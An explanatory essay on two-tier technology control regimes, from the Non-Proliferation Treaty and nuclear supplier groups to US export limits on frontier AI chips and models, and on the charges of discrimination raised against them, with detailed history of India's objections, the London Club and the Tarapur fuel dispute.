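# Two-tier technology control regimes and the charge of discrimination, from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to frontier AI

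## What a two-tier control regime is, and five ways it is called discriminatory

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, allows the United States to keep its nuclear arsenal but forbids Brazil to build one, though both are members. Article IX distinguishes them by date, defining a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five countries meet that test: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

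A two-tier control regime is a set of rules that gives one group of states rights or exemptions it denies to the others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-known example. Governments later built others around missiles, chemicals and military electronics. Since 2022 the United States has limited who may obtain the chips used for frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time) and, more recently, the models themselves. States on the lower tier, and some on the upper one, call such regimes discriminatory, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

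### The machinery of control

The controlled technology is usually dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a rocket that lifts a satellite can carry a warhead. Governments that want to stop the military use without interfering with the civilian one have two main instruments.

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. A country reports how much uranium and plutonium it holds, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find. Export control acts earlier, in the seller's country. A government publishes a list of goods with technical thresholds, and a firm must apply for a licence, which officials can refuse, before shipping a listed item abroad. Under the catch-all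 provision described in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, officials can also demand a licence for an unlisted item if they believe the buyer wants it for a weapon. Catch-all controls depend heavily on intelligence, so a refused buyer may never learn why.

Safeguards under the NPT rest on a treaty. A state that signs and ratifies it is bound by it, but can withdraw under Article X on three months' notice. Export controls mostly rest on supplier groups, in which exporting states informally agree what they will not sell and to whom. Members decide by consensus, tell each other which licences they have refused, and apply the common guidelines through their national laws. None of these commitments is legally binding. A buyer that members refuse has signed nothing and has usually had no say in the guidelines.

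The main regimes in which the charge of discrimination has come up are these (membership figures for the supplier groups are the consortium's):

| Regime | Began | Form | Subject | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Signed 1968, in force 1970 | Treaty | Nuclear weapons | About 190 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | 1974 | Supplier group | Nuclear exports | 48 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Supplier group | Chemical and biological exports | 42 and the EU |
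| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | 1987 | Supplier group | Missiles, rockets, drones | 35 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Supplier group | Conventional arms and related dual-use goods | 42 |
| Nuclear Security Summits | 2010–2016 | Leaders' meetings | Protection of nuclear material | By invitation |
| US limits on AI chips and models | 2022 | National export control | Frontier AI | None |

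The distinction between holding a technology and using it matters more for frontier AI than for warheads. Holding a model means having its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can run it on suitable computers without permission, and nobody can reliably recall a copy once it is out. Most people and most governments do not hold frontier models but send requests over the internet to a company that does. The nearest nuclear parallel is the difference between owning an enrichment plant and buying fuel from the owner, though a reactor runs for some time on fuel already delivered, whereas a model provider can end access in minutes. According to TRT World, Anthropic, a US developer, announced on 12 June 2026 that it had received a government directive to suspend foreigners' access to two models, and it disabled them for every customer because it could not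 quickly establish who counted as foreign.

### The five charges

The charge of unequal status is that the rules give some states a privileged legal position. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998, but because of the NPT's 1967 cut-off, it would have to give up its weapons to join the treaty.

The charge of unequal burden is that inspections and costs fall on the states without the technology, while the states that have it are largely exempt. Brazil must place all its civilian nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, whereas the five nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily. Inspectors see only a tiny fraction of the five powers' facilities, according to the political scientist Nina Tannenwald in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*.

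Denial of peaceful use is the charge that security controls block legitimate civilian development. Tannenwald (2013) gives the example of South Korea, which wanted to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel to become a nuclear exporter, but the United States was unwilling to lift its ban. The NPT gives grounds for this complaint, since Article IV affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination".

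Another charge is exclusion from rule-making, meaning that the states the rules bind or affect had no part in writing them. The Group of Seven industrial powers set up the missile regime among themselves in 1987, and countries that hoped to buy rocket technology faced guidelines that were already written.

The fifth charge, selective exception, is that governments waive the rules for friends and enforce them on others. Many non-nuclear states believe that India and Israel, which built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, receive gentler treatment than Iran, which joined the treaty.

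The last of these is a different kind of complaint from the one about status. A government can accept two tiers and still object that officials apply them unfairly, or object to the tiers themselves even if officials apply them consistently. The Iranian example also shows how quickly the facts come into dispute. Tannenwald observes that the case against Iran rested on its breaches of its safeguards agreements, which are promises that a non-member does not make in the same form. Defenders of the regime take this to mean that the cases are different, while critics take it as proof that states gain by staying out.

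### One remedy, another grievance

Diplomats tend to conflate the charges, and a speech at the United Nations may contain all five. The distinction matters because a concession that addresses one charge can leave another unresolved.

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons each impose the same prohibition on every party, so they create no privileged class and the charge of unequal status does not apply. The complaint about peaceful use still arises. A background paper by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) reports that members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, have protested for many years that trade restrictions hamper the access to civilian technology that these treaties, like the NPT, promise them.

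After India's 1974 nuclear test, the supplier groups kept it out for decades. The NSG granted it a waiver in 2008, and it joined the missile regime in 2016 and Wassenaar in 2017, according to *India and the Multilateral Export Control Regimes (MECRs)*. The waiver opened nuclear trade to India but did not make it a member of the NSG, and its bid for membership ended in a stand-off at the group's 2016 meeting in Seoul, according to the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi (ORF, 2018). India did become a member of the missile regime, but trade lagged there. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2023) found that the United States had continued to review satellite exports, even to fellow members, under a "presumption of denial", meaning that licensing officials start from refusal and the applicant has to persuade them to approve the export. Neither the waiver nor membership of the missile regime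 changed the NPT's 1967 cutoff date for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state.

A remedy for the charge of denial can also create a new grievance. To reassure countries that gave up making their own reactor fuel, the IAEA approved a fuel bank, a reserve they could draw on. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Soltanieh, denounced the plan as "nuclear apartheid", saying it would infringe on states' own fuel production. He had an interest in protecting Iran's enrichment programme, but Tannenwald says that many non-nuclear states share the sentiment. She counts at least eighteen countries, mostly rich and powerful, that already enrich uranium.

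Even states that lead the supplier groups may support complaints about technology controls. Since 2021 China has put three resolutions on "peaceful uses" before the UN General Assembly, each expressing concern at undue restrictions on technology transfers. Votes in favour rose from 78 in 2021 to 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024. Brazil abstained in 2022 but voted yes in 2024, at the end of its terms chairing both the NSG and the missile regime. SIPRI does not give Brazil's reasons, but the text had changed between the two votes. The demand that the supplier groups be open to all states had softened into a call for them to be "transparent and inclusive", while the language on restrictions had hardened. A state already in the groups could find the later version easier to support. SIPRI adds that many governments saw the whole campaign as China's response to US controls on advanced chips, so the vote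 count probably overstates how many states object to the supplier groups themselves.

Western governments answer the charge of denial by saying that nobody has shown export controls to measurably affect development. They also cite studies in which countries that adopt controls take a larger part in high-technology trade. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because countries with a lot of such trade have the most reason to adopt controls. SIPRI considers supply-side restrictions one factor among many, and says that sanctions often matter more.

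### The case for unequal rules

The NPT rests on the claim in its preamble that the spread of nuclear weapons "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war". Each additional nuclear-armed state adds weapons that could go off by accident or in unauthorized hands, and could turn another regional quarrel nuclear. On this view, states without nuclear weapons also benefit from the treaty. Brazil gives up the bomb, and in return its neighbours do too. According to Graham and Shaw (1998), the belief that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security helped bring about the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995. Thomas Graham led the US effort at the conference that extended it, so he knew the arguments well and had a stake in their success.

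Christopher Ford, a former US non-proliferation official, makes the most uncompromising defence. In *Haves and Have-Nots* (2011), he says that states have always tried to keep military inventions to themselves, and that excluded states have always wanted those inventions without making a moral case of it. Critics of the NPT reply that nuclear weapons are special. Ford agrees, but argues that if the weapons can destroy civilization, avoiding that outcome is what matters, and an unfair distribution that avoids it is "a perfectly good solution". Giving the weapons to more countries would make the distribution fairer but increase the danger. He adds that critics cannot comfortably claim both that the weapons give a decisive advantage and that they are useless enough to abolish.

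Ford's argument is strong against remedying unequal status by letting more states hold nuclear weapons, but much weaker against remedying it by reducing the number of holders. He concedes that whether anyone should possess nuclear weapons is a real moral question, and denies only that it is a question about fairness. A preference for few holders also doesn't explain why the holders should be these five. Jaswant Singh, adviser to India's prime minister at the time of the 1998 tests, pressed this point in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), asking why the weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they make the five powers more secure. A defender can answer that any freeze must begin on some date and that every later date would have admitted more states. That is a reason to keep the existing cutoff, but it doesn't depend on the merits of the five. Ford's reasoning hardly applies to the charges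 of denial of peaceful use and selective exception. A waiver for a friendly nuclear-armed state does not reduce the number of holders.

The other defence is consent. Sovereign states may agree to unequal terms if they get something in return, and nearly all of them joined the NPT. Tannenwald accepts that rules can be unequal if the inequality has a principled basis. In the NPT that basis is a bargain: most states renounce nuclear weapons, the five nuclear-weapon states pursue disarmament, and everyone shares in peaceful technology. She objects that the non-nuclear states agreed to a temporary inequality and now suspect it is permanent. Consent also covers only the states that gave it. It is a fair reply to Brazil over the NPT, a weaker one to India, which refused to sign, and no reply to a state that a supplier group turns away.

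The two writers' real disagreement is over whether any of this resentment affects what states do. Tannenwald rejects the view, which she attributes to conservative critics, that complaints of unfairness are "a cynical rationalization" for seeking the bomb, because states that don't want the bomb regularly make them too. Ford had used the same phrase, but as one of two possibilities, the other being "genuine resentment". Tannenwald does give an example of the complaint harming the regime. At one NPT review conference, the non-aligned states declined to accept stronger inspections, which would have fallen mostly on them.

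### "Nuclear apartheid" and "technological apartheid"

Apartheid was the legal system by which South Africa's white minority separated and ruled the country's population by race until the early 1990s. "Nuclear apartheid" likens the division between nuclear-armed and other states to that system. "Technological apartheid" extends the comparison to withholding useful modern technology from developing countries. Both terms are political accusations. George Perkovich, an American scholar of India's nuclear programme, writes in *Think Again* (1998) that Indian officials were using the word "apartheid" for the non-proliferation regime by the late 1960s.

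The phrase has been used for several different complaints. Singh used it mainly to mean that most of the world was protected by somebody's nuclear weapons while Africa and southern Asia were not. For Soltanieh, it concerned the right to make nuclear fuel. In February 1998 an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, *Dispel South Asia's Nuclear Cloud*, applied it to US sanctions on Pakistan, a complaint about unequal treatment of two rivals. The Indian magazine Swarajya wrote of "systematic apartheid" in missile controls and declared it over once India had joined the regime. By June 2026 a contributor to Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum on constitutional law, was describing nationality-based limits on AI as part of a wider "passport apartheid".

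Many people reject the comparison with apartheid. South Africa's laws sorted individuals by race and were imposed without the majority's consent. The NPT sorts states by when they tested a nuclear weapon, which puts China in the upper tier and Germany and Canada in the lower, and any member can leave. Some of the sharpest dissent came from South Asia, where a critic in the magazine Himal Southasian dismissed the fight against "nuclear apartheid" as an apologist's excuse for India's 1998 tests, which took place when the threat to India had diminished. Perkovich took a middle position. He wrote that race and religion affect how people in former colonies see the regime, and that one need not accept the accusation of racism to recognize its political power.

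South Africa has been on several sides of this dispute. Its apartheid government built nuclear weapons, and F. W. de Klerk, the last apartheid president, secretly decided to dismantle them and join the NPT. South Africa chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group in December 2024 and voted for all three of China's resolutions.

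## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of state, 1965–1970

On 19 November 1965, almost two years before the United States and the Soviet Union produced a common draft of the NPT, the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 2028, which set out five principles for such a treaty. The treaty should leave no loopholes through which nuclear weapons could spread. It should embody "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. It should be a step towards disarmament, have workable provisions to make it effective, and not interfere with the right of states to declare their own region free of nuclear weapons. When India rejected the finished treaty in 1968, its main complaint was that the text lacked the balance the Assembly had asked for.

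### How the balance of obligations entered the talks

Neither superpower had wanted principles of that kind. The United States thought a 1961 resolution sponsored by Ireland gave enough guidance. The Soviet Union proposed two principles, both of them prohibitions that did not mention disarmament. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Shaker (1980), who sat on Egypt's delegation during the negotiations, traces the alternative to an October 1965 speech by his colleague Ismail Fahmy. Fahmy warned that a treaty granting the nuclear powers privileges at the expense of the others would be "a one-sided agreement" that many states would hesitate to join.

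Fahmy then drafted a resolution for the eight non-aligned members (Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden) of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva body that would negotiate the treaty. After almost daily talks with Washington and Moscow, they had a text that both would support, and the Assembly passed it by 93 votes to none, with five abstentions. The resolution's vagueness helped it pass. Pakistan, which abstained, correctly complained that the principles sounded like platitudes and would invite conflicting interpretations. Guinea also abstained, partly because it believed the nuclear powers only meant to legalize their monopoly. The charge of unequal status was therefore made before there was any agreed draft of the treaty.

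The eight non-aligned states had seats in the committee, which weakens the charge that they were excluded from rule-making. The charge still has some force, because the United States and the Soviet Union worked out the core articles between themselves and presented the committee with identical drafts in August 1967. Two of the five states that the treaty privileges also took no part in the negotiations, since France boycotted them and China was not a member of the committee.

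### Who promises what, and who checks

The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. These are its main promises:

| Article | Who promises | What they promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | Not to transfer nuclear explosives, or control over them, to anyone; not to help other states make them | Nobody |
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear explosives | The IAEA, under Article III |
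| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states | To accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material | The IAEA |
| III | All members | To supply nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards | The IAEA, in the buyer's country |
| IV | All members | To facilitate the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology | Nobody |
| VI | All members | To pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Nobody |

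The superpowers put the most effort into Articles I and II, where their own interests were at stake. The United States had proposed a nuclear force shared by several NATO allies, and the Soviet Union feared that this would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. Shaker describes long negotiations to prevent the transfer of weapons through an alliance. The superpowers had more reason to honour the first principle of Resolution 2028, which ruled out loopholes, than any of the others.

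The treaty requires inspections only in non-nuclear states. The identical drafts of August 1967 left the safeguards article blank, and India's delegate argued that if non-nuclear states had to prove they were not making weapons, there was "equal, if not greater, justification" for checking that nuclear states were not handing them over. The final text never addressed this objection. The usual reply is that safeguards detect the diversion of civilian material to weapons, which is no violation for a state that may lawfully make them. This explains why inspecting an American power reactor would reveal little about American compliance, but it doesn't answer India's point about transfers, which Article I prohibits. Non-nuclear states still bear the burden of inspection, as the critics say.

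The lower tier did win improvements on peaceful technology, though mostly in wording. Article IV calls the right to peaceful nuclear energy "inalienable" but makes it subject to Articles I and II. In late May 1968, while the UN General Assembly was debating the draft treaty, the sponsors of the resolution commending it added a paragraph to the resolution's preamble stating that all signatories would be able to acquire nuclear material and equipment for peaceful purposes. But the preamble to an Assembly resolution does not bind suppliers, and the supplier groups of the 1970s would test this assurance.

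To withdraw under Article X, a member must decide that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests, and must explain those events to the other members and the Security Council. The same article gave the treaty an initial life of 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it. That vote was the non-nuclear states' strongest source of leverage, and they gave it up in 1995 when the treaty was extended indefinitely.

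### A class closed by date

Article IX(3) is in effect a list of five countries, though it does not name them. It is worded as a criteria-based rule, which would admit any state that met published conditions, but its cut-off date of 1 January 1967 had already passed when the superpowers tabled their common draft, so no further state could qualify.

The test also depends only on what a state did before the deadline. A state that built bombs without exploding one by then falls in the lower tier, however large its arsenal later becomes, and a nuclear-weapon state that scrapped its arsenal would still meet the definition. The lower tier cannot vote to change the definition, because Article VIII gives every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty a veto over amendments.

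India had particular reason to resent the date. China had tested its first bomb in October 1964, so it qualified for the upper tier although it had not helped to write the treaty and did not then intend to sign it. The treaty did not restrain China while it stayed outside, and if China ever joined, it would do so as a nuclear-weapon state. India, which had not tested, could join only by giving up the option of building its own bomb in response to China's.

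### India's objections in Geneva

India argued from the start that the nuclear powers were using the word "proliferation" too narrowly. By 1966 its representative was telling the General Assembly that the word should also cover states that already had nuclear weapons building more of them, which negotiators came to call vertical proliferation. By that definition, a treaty that stopped India from building weapons but left the United States free to build more warheads would prevent only one of the two kinds of proliferation.

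In March 1967 the foreign minister, M. C. Chagla, set out India's public conditions in parliament, insisting that the treaty must not be discriminatory or unequal and must not impede peaceful nuclear science (Lok Sabha, *Statement re. Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1967). Narasimhan, then deputy editor of the Madras newspaper The Hindu, described India's two main concerns as a guarantee of protection against a Chinese nuclear attack and complete freedom to develop peaceful technology.

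The word "apartheid" is usually said to have entered the argument on 23 May 1967, when V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate in Geneva, said that countries with civil nuclear programmes could tolerate a "nuclear weapons apartheid", but not an "atomic apartheid" in their peaceful development. The attribution is less secure than it is usually taken to be. IDSA's *NPT@50*, a study of Indian archive papers from a defence institute in New Delhi, places the phrase "atomic apartheid" at that meeting and at another in February 1968, but credits both speeches to a different Indian official, M. A. Husain. Trivedi is the likelier speaker in 1967, since he spoke for India in the committee that June and September. Husain may well have repeated the phrase the following year. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *Is "It's Not Fair" a Childish Response to Being Denied Nuclear Weapons*, Jaswant Singh may have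 been the first to apply the phrase to weapons, in 1998. If the usual account is right, Trivedi had already done so about thirty years earlier.

In the contrast attributed to Trivedi, India could live with unequal status for a time, but not with denial of peaceful use. Singh's 1998 complaint put the emphasis almost the other way round, on who enjoys nuclear protection. The mood in parliament in 1967 was similar to Trivedi's, and eight days after the May meeting a speaker in the Lok Sabha accused the nuclear powers of trying to stop other nations from conducting even peaceful experiments.

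IDSA's archive papers suggest that India's protest was partly tactical. In a note of 11 April 1968, Husain advised the government on how to present a refusal that it had evidently already decided on. He admitted that it would be hard to justify putting disarmament measures into a treaty about the spread of weapons, but recommended keeping up the argument about vertical proliferation to "justify our decision not to sign NPT". A committee of senior officials went further, recommending that India vote for any amendment that strengthened the disarmament provisions and then explain that the amendment did not go far enough. The prime minister's secretary, P. N. Haksar, wrote that India should judge the treaty "in terms of our interests".

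IDSA concludes that idealism masked national interest. The papers show that by April 1968 no likely concession would have secured India's signature. They are weaker evidence about 1965 to 1967, when Indian diplomats helped to draft Resolution 2028 and an envoy toured the major capitals asking for security guarantees. They also separate interest from grievance less neatly than IDSA implies. Haksar's instructions, which were not for publication, repeat the objections that inspections would fall only on non-nuclear states and that the treaty could hamper peaceful work. One of the interests at stake was the cut-off date itself and the standing it gave China.

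### Brazil, Argentina and peaceful explosions

Much of the dispute over denial of peaceful use concerned a technology that barely existed. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for large civil works such as digging harbours, and India was interested in using them to extract copper. The treaty forbids non-nuclear states from making any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose, on the ground that any such device could also be used as a weapon. The United States offered to carry out peaceful explosions for other countries on a commercial basis, which India denounced as an "atomic commercial super-monopoly".

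Brazil took much the same position. It held that every member of the IAEA should have access to peaceful explosions, whether or not it had joined the NPT. It also claimed the right to make and detonate its own devices under international supervision. That claim was awkward because Brazil had signed the 1967 treaty making Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and the signatories disagreed about what the treaty allowed. Mexico, the treaty's chief promoter, told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (1967) that peaceful explosions must not become a pretext for acquiring weapons.

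Mexico had the stronger technical argument. Husain conceded in private advice that the distinction between peaceful and military explosives was "scientifically untenable". A defender of Brazil could still say that the treaty resolved the difficulty entirely at the expense of the states without nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers kept the right to develop the technology, and other states would have to buy its use from them.

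Article V was meant to compensate the non-nuclear members by giving them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. The draft of January 1968 obliged members only to "co-operate" in making those benefits available. India objected that this created no binding commitment to provide anything, and Argentina also raised the matter. At Mexico's suggestion, the final text requires each member to take "appropriate measures to ensure" that the benefits reach non-nuclear members without discrimination. The US representative said the new language bound the parties "explicitly and emphatically". The US Atomic Energy Commission, which would have had to supply the explosions, later told Congress that Article V did not define those measures or set any level of effort or timetable. Its chairman added that the treaty did not oblige the nuclear powers to carry out experiments abroad.

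The wording did not satisfy Brazil, and the parties continued to adjust the terms after the treaty took effect. At their first review conference, in 1975, they agreed that states outside the treaty could also receive peaceful explosion services. Shaker thought this concession was meant to dissuade countries like Brazil from building their own explosives. India rejected it because the nuclear powers would still control the technology.

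### The vote of June 1968

On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. India, Brazil and Argentina abstained, as did France, which already had nuclear weapons. Brazil, Burma and India, three of the eight countries that had sponsored Resolution 2028, were unwilling to endorse the resulting treaty.

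The tally is a poor measure of how strongly governments objected. India's delegation had instructions to abstain and to avoid a polemical tone. It was told not to propose amendments or lead any attempt to delay the treaty, because New Delhi did not want to offend the superpowers and still hoped for foreign aid. In its speech India was blunter, saying that the text did not conform to Resolution 2028, applied safeguards to only some states, and set no time limit for halting the growth of existing arsenals. It called the promise to negotiate disarmament an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it".

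### Is Article VI a condition?

The defence of the treaty as a bargain is only as strong as the nuclear powers' commitments under it. It therefore matters a great deal whether the other promises are conditional on disarmament or disarmament is just one promise among several.

The text favours the second reading. In Article VI each party, nuclear-armed or not, "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but the article sets no deadline for results. Article II does not allow a non-nuclear state to build weapons if the negotiations fail, and Article X ties withdrawal to a threat to the state's supreme interests. The drafting history also supports this reading. The superpowers' drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. They added Article VI the following January, after pressure from non-aligned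 members, but did not make the treaty depend on it.

An undertaking is still an obligation, and a state that signed in the expectation of disarmament has a fair complaint if none follows. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice read the duty as requiring states to conclude the negotiations as well as pursue them. Graham and Shaw go further, saying that the treaty "mandates the ultimate abolition" of nuclear weapons. Members have behaved as though something was owed. According to research that Tannenwald cites, disputes over Article VI were the main reason the parties to the 1995 conference could not agree on a final declaration about the treaty's record. The bargain is therefore real as a political expectation, but the non-nuclear states have no legal recourse if it is not kept, except to leave the treaty.

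India itself was uneasy with the language of exchange. Trivedi told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament on 27 June 1967 that non-proliferation had nothing to do with compensation. This fits India's broad definition of proliferation, which included the growth of existing arsenals. Under that definition, halting the growth is part of the treaty's subject, and the nuclear powers cannot present it as a favour granted in return for something.

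Some defenders also reject the idea of an exchange between the two tiers, but on the ground that the treaty's value lies in restraining neighbours. A delegate to the UN General Assembly argued in 1966 that one country's bomb prompts its neighbours to build their own, so renouncing the weapon is "the highest form of security". He estimated that a hundred or more UN members had neither the capacity nor the desire to build nuclear weapons, while ten or fifteen could do so without undue strain. The treaty required little of the hundred beyond accepting inspections, and it bound the few neighbours they had reason to fear. US officials were worried about the same few states. *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty's making, opens in May 1968 with Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, asking how long it would be until "Germany, Japan, Italy, India, and others" built the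 bomb.

This is the best explanation of why so many states accepted unequal terms, and it holds even if they distrusted the nuclear powers. A Danish government could doubt that the superpowers would ever disarm and still prefer a treaty that kept West Germany non-nuclear. But this reasoning could not justify the treaty to a state whose dangerous neighbour was in the upper tier. The Security Council tried to reassure such states on 19 June 1968 with Resolution 255, which welcomed the nuclear powers' promises to assist any non-nuclear member of the treaty that came under nuclear attack. India objected to making this protection depend on membership. In his private note, Husain also worried that if India talked too much about the Chinese threat, the nuclear powers might offer more assurances, which would make a refusal to sign harder to defend.

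## The nuclear supplier groups after India's 1974 test

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device beneath the Rajasthan desert and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, something it had refused to give up during the NPT talks. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful work. The United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Such a reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which a chemical plant can then extract from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing.

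India did not have to deceive any inspectors. Stewart (2025) explains in *Finally a functional regime* that the CIRUS reactor had no safeguards because Canada agreed to supply it before the IAEA existed. India had not signed the NPT either. It had promised to use the reactor peacefully, and maintained that a peaceful explosion kept the promise. Canada disagreed, but neither it nor the United States had secured a right to inspect. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to his Canadian counterpart that the American safeguards had been "lousy".

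### Why exporters thought the treaty was not enough

Article III of the NPT already forbade members to supply non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process it, unless the material was under IAEA safeguards. The treaty does not define that phrase. From 1971, fifteen exporting states met in Vienna as a committee under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on what it covered. The committee's papers, collected in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026), show that these states also wanted exporters to compete on equal terms. The committee published its "trigger list" of items whose export requires safeguards in September 1974, less than four months after India's test.

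The Zangger Committee still exists, with 39 members, all parties to the NPT. It interprets one paragraph of that treaty, and in 1974 this narrow role was its weakness. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the NPT and stayed out of the committee, and US officials worried that it would undercut the others by selling listed items without safeguards. The committee's list covered equipment but not know-how, such as the plans for an enrichment plant. Its rules also applied safeguards only to what a buyer imported, so a country outside the treaty could buy an inspected reactor and build an uninspected one beside it.

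### Seven suppliers in London

Kissinger wanted a new group that did not depend on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), his advisers offered him a choice between a large public conference and a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear states, and he chose the small one. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany first met in London in April 1975. This group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, or "London Club".

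France nearly stayed away because its diplomats were afraid of appearing to join a "cartel" of nuclear haves and of being outvoted in it. West Germany would not come without France, so Kissinger gave written assurances that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and make no decision retroactive, so that France would not have to reopen contracts it had already signed.

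The hardest dispute was over whether to require full-scope safeguards, which meant selling only to states that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. Canada pressed for the requirement. France refused, arguing that it was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on states that had rejected the treaty, as France itself had. In November 1975 the seven suppliers settled for safeguards on the traded items and on certain plants built with imported technology.

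France also objected that any link between exports and NPT membership was discriminatory, and sought confirmation that the guidelines would cover members and non-members alike. Applying the same guidelines to both put treaty members at a disadvantage. Mexico, as a member, had to open all its nuclear material to inspection, while a country outside the treaty could buy the same reactor and open only that reactor. Here a nuclear-armed state made the charge of discrimination, and it led to a weaker control.

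The charge of exclusion from rule-making fits the London meetings well. The group grew to fifteen states, mostly European, and in November 1975 it discussed admitting developing "customer" countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but decided nothing. The Financial Times had reported on the secret talks that October. The State Department was reluctant to publish guidelines that lacked full-scope safeguards, but it wanted to dispel fears in the developing world of a "secret cartel". The IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254, which let critics read the rules but gave them no say in the content.

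### How a sale works under the guidelines

Suppose a Swiss company wanted to sell heavy water to Argentina in 1979. Under the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978), Swiss officials would first check whether the sale fell under the trigger list, which covers sales of more than 200 kilograms of deuterium (the heavy hydrogen in heavy water) to one country in a year. If it did, they would need a formal assurance from the Argentine government, not just the customer, that the heavy water would not contribute to any nuclear explosive, even a "peaceful" one. The two governments would also agree on how to guard the material, and IAEA safeguards would have to cover it. Argentina would need Switzerland's consent to resell the heavy water, and the new buyer would have to give the same assurances.

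Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants are subject to tighter conditions. Suppliers should "exercise restraint" in selling them, and a buyer may not enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent. If the buyer builds another plant of the same type within an agreed period, at least twenty years from the first plant's opening, the suppliers presume that it copied the imported technology, and the new plant must also be open to inspection.

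The Nuclear Suppliers Group does not vote on individual sales, but it changes its guidelines by consensus, so any one member can block a change. If a buyer explodes a nuclear device, members should consult and may agree to end nuclear transfers to it.

Since 1992 members have also sent each other denial notices for dual-use goods. When one government refuses a sale, the others have agreed not to approve that transfer without consulting it. This stops a buyer from taking a rejected order to the next country, and it also means one government's suspicion can close several markets to that buyer.

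### Tarapur: new conditions on an old contract

General Electric built the two reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, which entered commercial service in 1969. They were open to IAEA inspectors and had no part in India's 1974 test. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply their enriched uranium for thirty years, and India promised to use no other. India could not make this fuel itself, so it depended on the United States.

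In March 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. The condition would extend to existing agreements after a grace period of about two years. To keep receiving fuel for Tarapur, India would therefore have to open CIRUS and its other uninspected plants. Congress gave India no protection like the one Kissinger had promised France, that the suppliers would not touch contracts it had already signed.

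India argued that one party could not rewrite an agreement by passing a domestic law. Tarapur was already under inspection, and the 1963 agreement did not require India to open anything else to inspection. India also warned that if the Americans stopped deliveries, it would consider itself free of its own obligations. These included the inspections and the rule that both governments had to be satisfied about safeguards before India reprocessed Tarapur's spent fuel, which contained plutonium. Supporters of the Act replied that the treaty's members had accepted inspection of everything, and that supplying India on easier terms would reward it for staying out. India had the better argument about the contract. The American argument about fairness to other states was sound, but it was a reason to refuse new agreements, and the United States had made this one before the NPT existed.

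In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear exports, unanimously refused two shipments to India of about 38 tons of uranium in all. President Carter overruled it, exempting India from a rule less than three years old that was meant to end special treatment. He argued that the applications predated the deadline and that a cut-off would weaken American influence and put the inspections at risk. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to stop him, but the Senate let the sale proceed by 48 votes to 46, and blocking the president required both chambers.

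The exemption only postponed the break, since the Act plainly covered later shipments. In July 1982 President Reagan and India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, announced that France would supply the fuel. The rest of the 1963 agreement, including the inspections, stayed in force, and the two governments left their disagreement over reprocessing unresolved. India got its fuel without opening any more plants to inspection, and the United States complied with its own law and kept the safeguards at Tarapur. The arrangement was possible because France still did not require full-scope safeguards.

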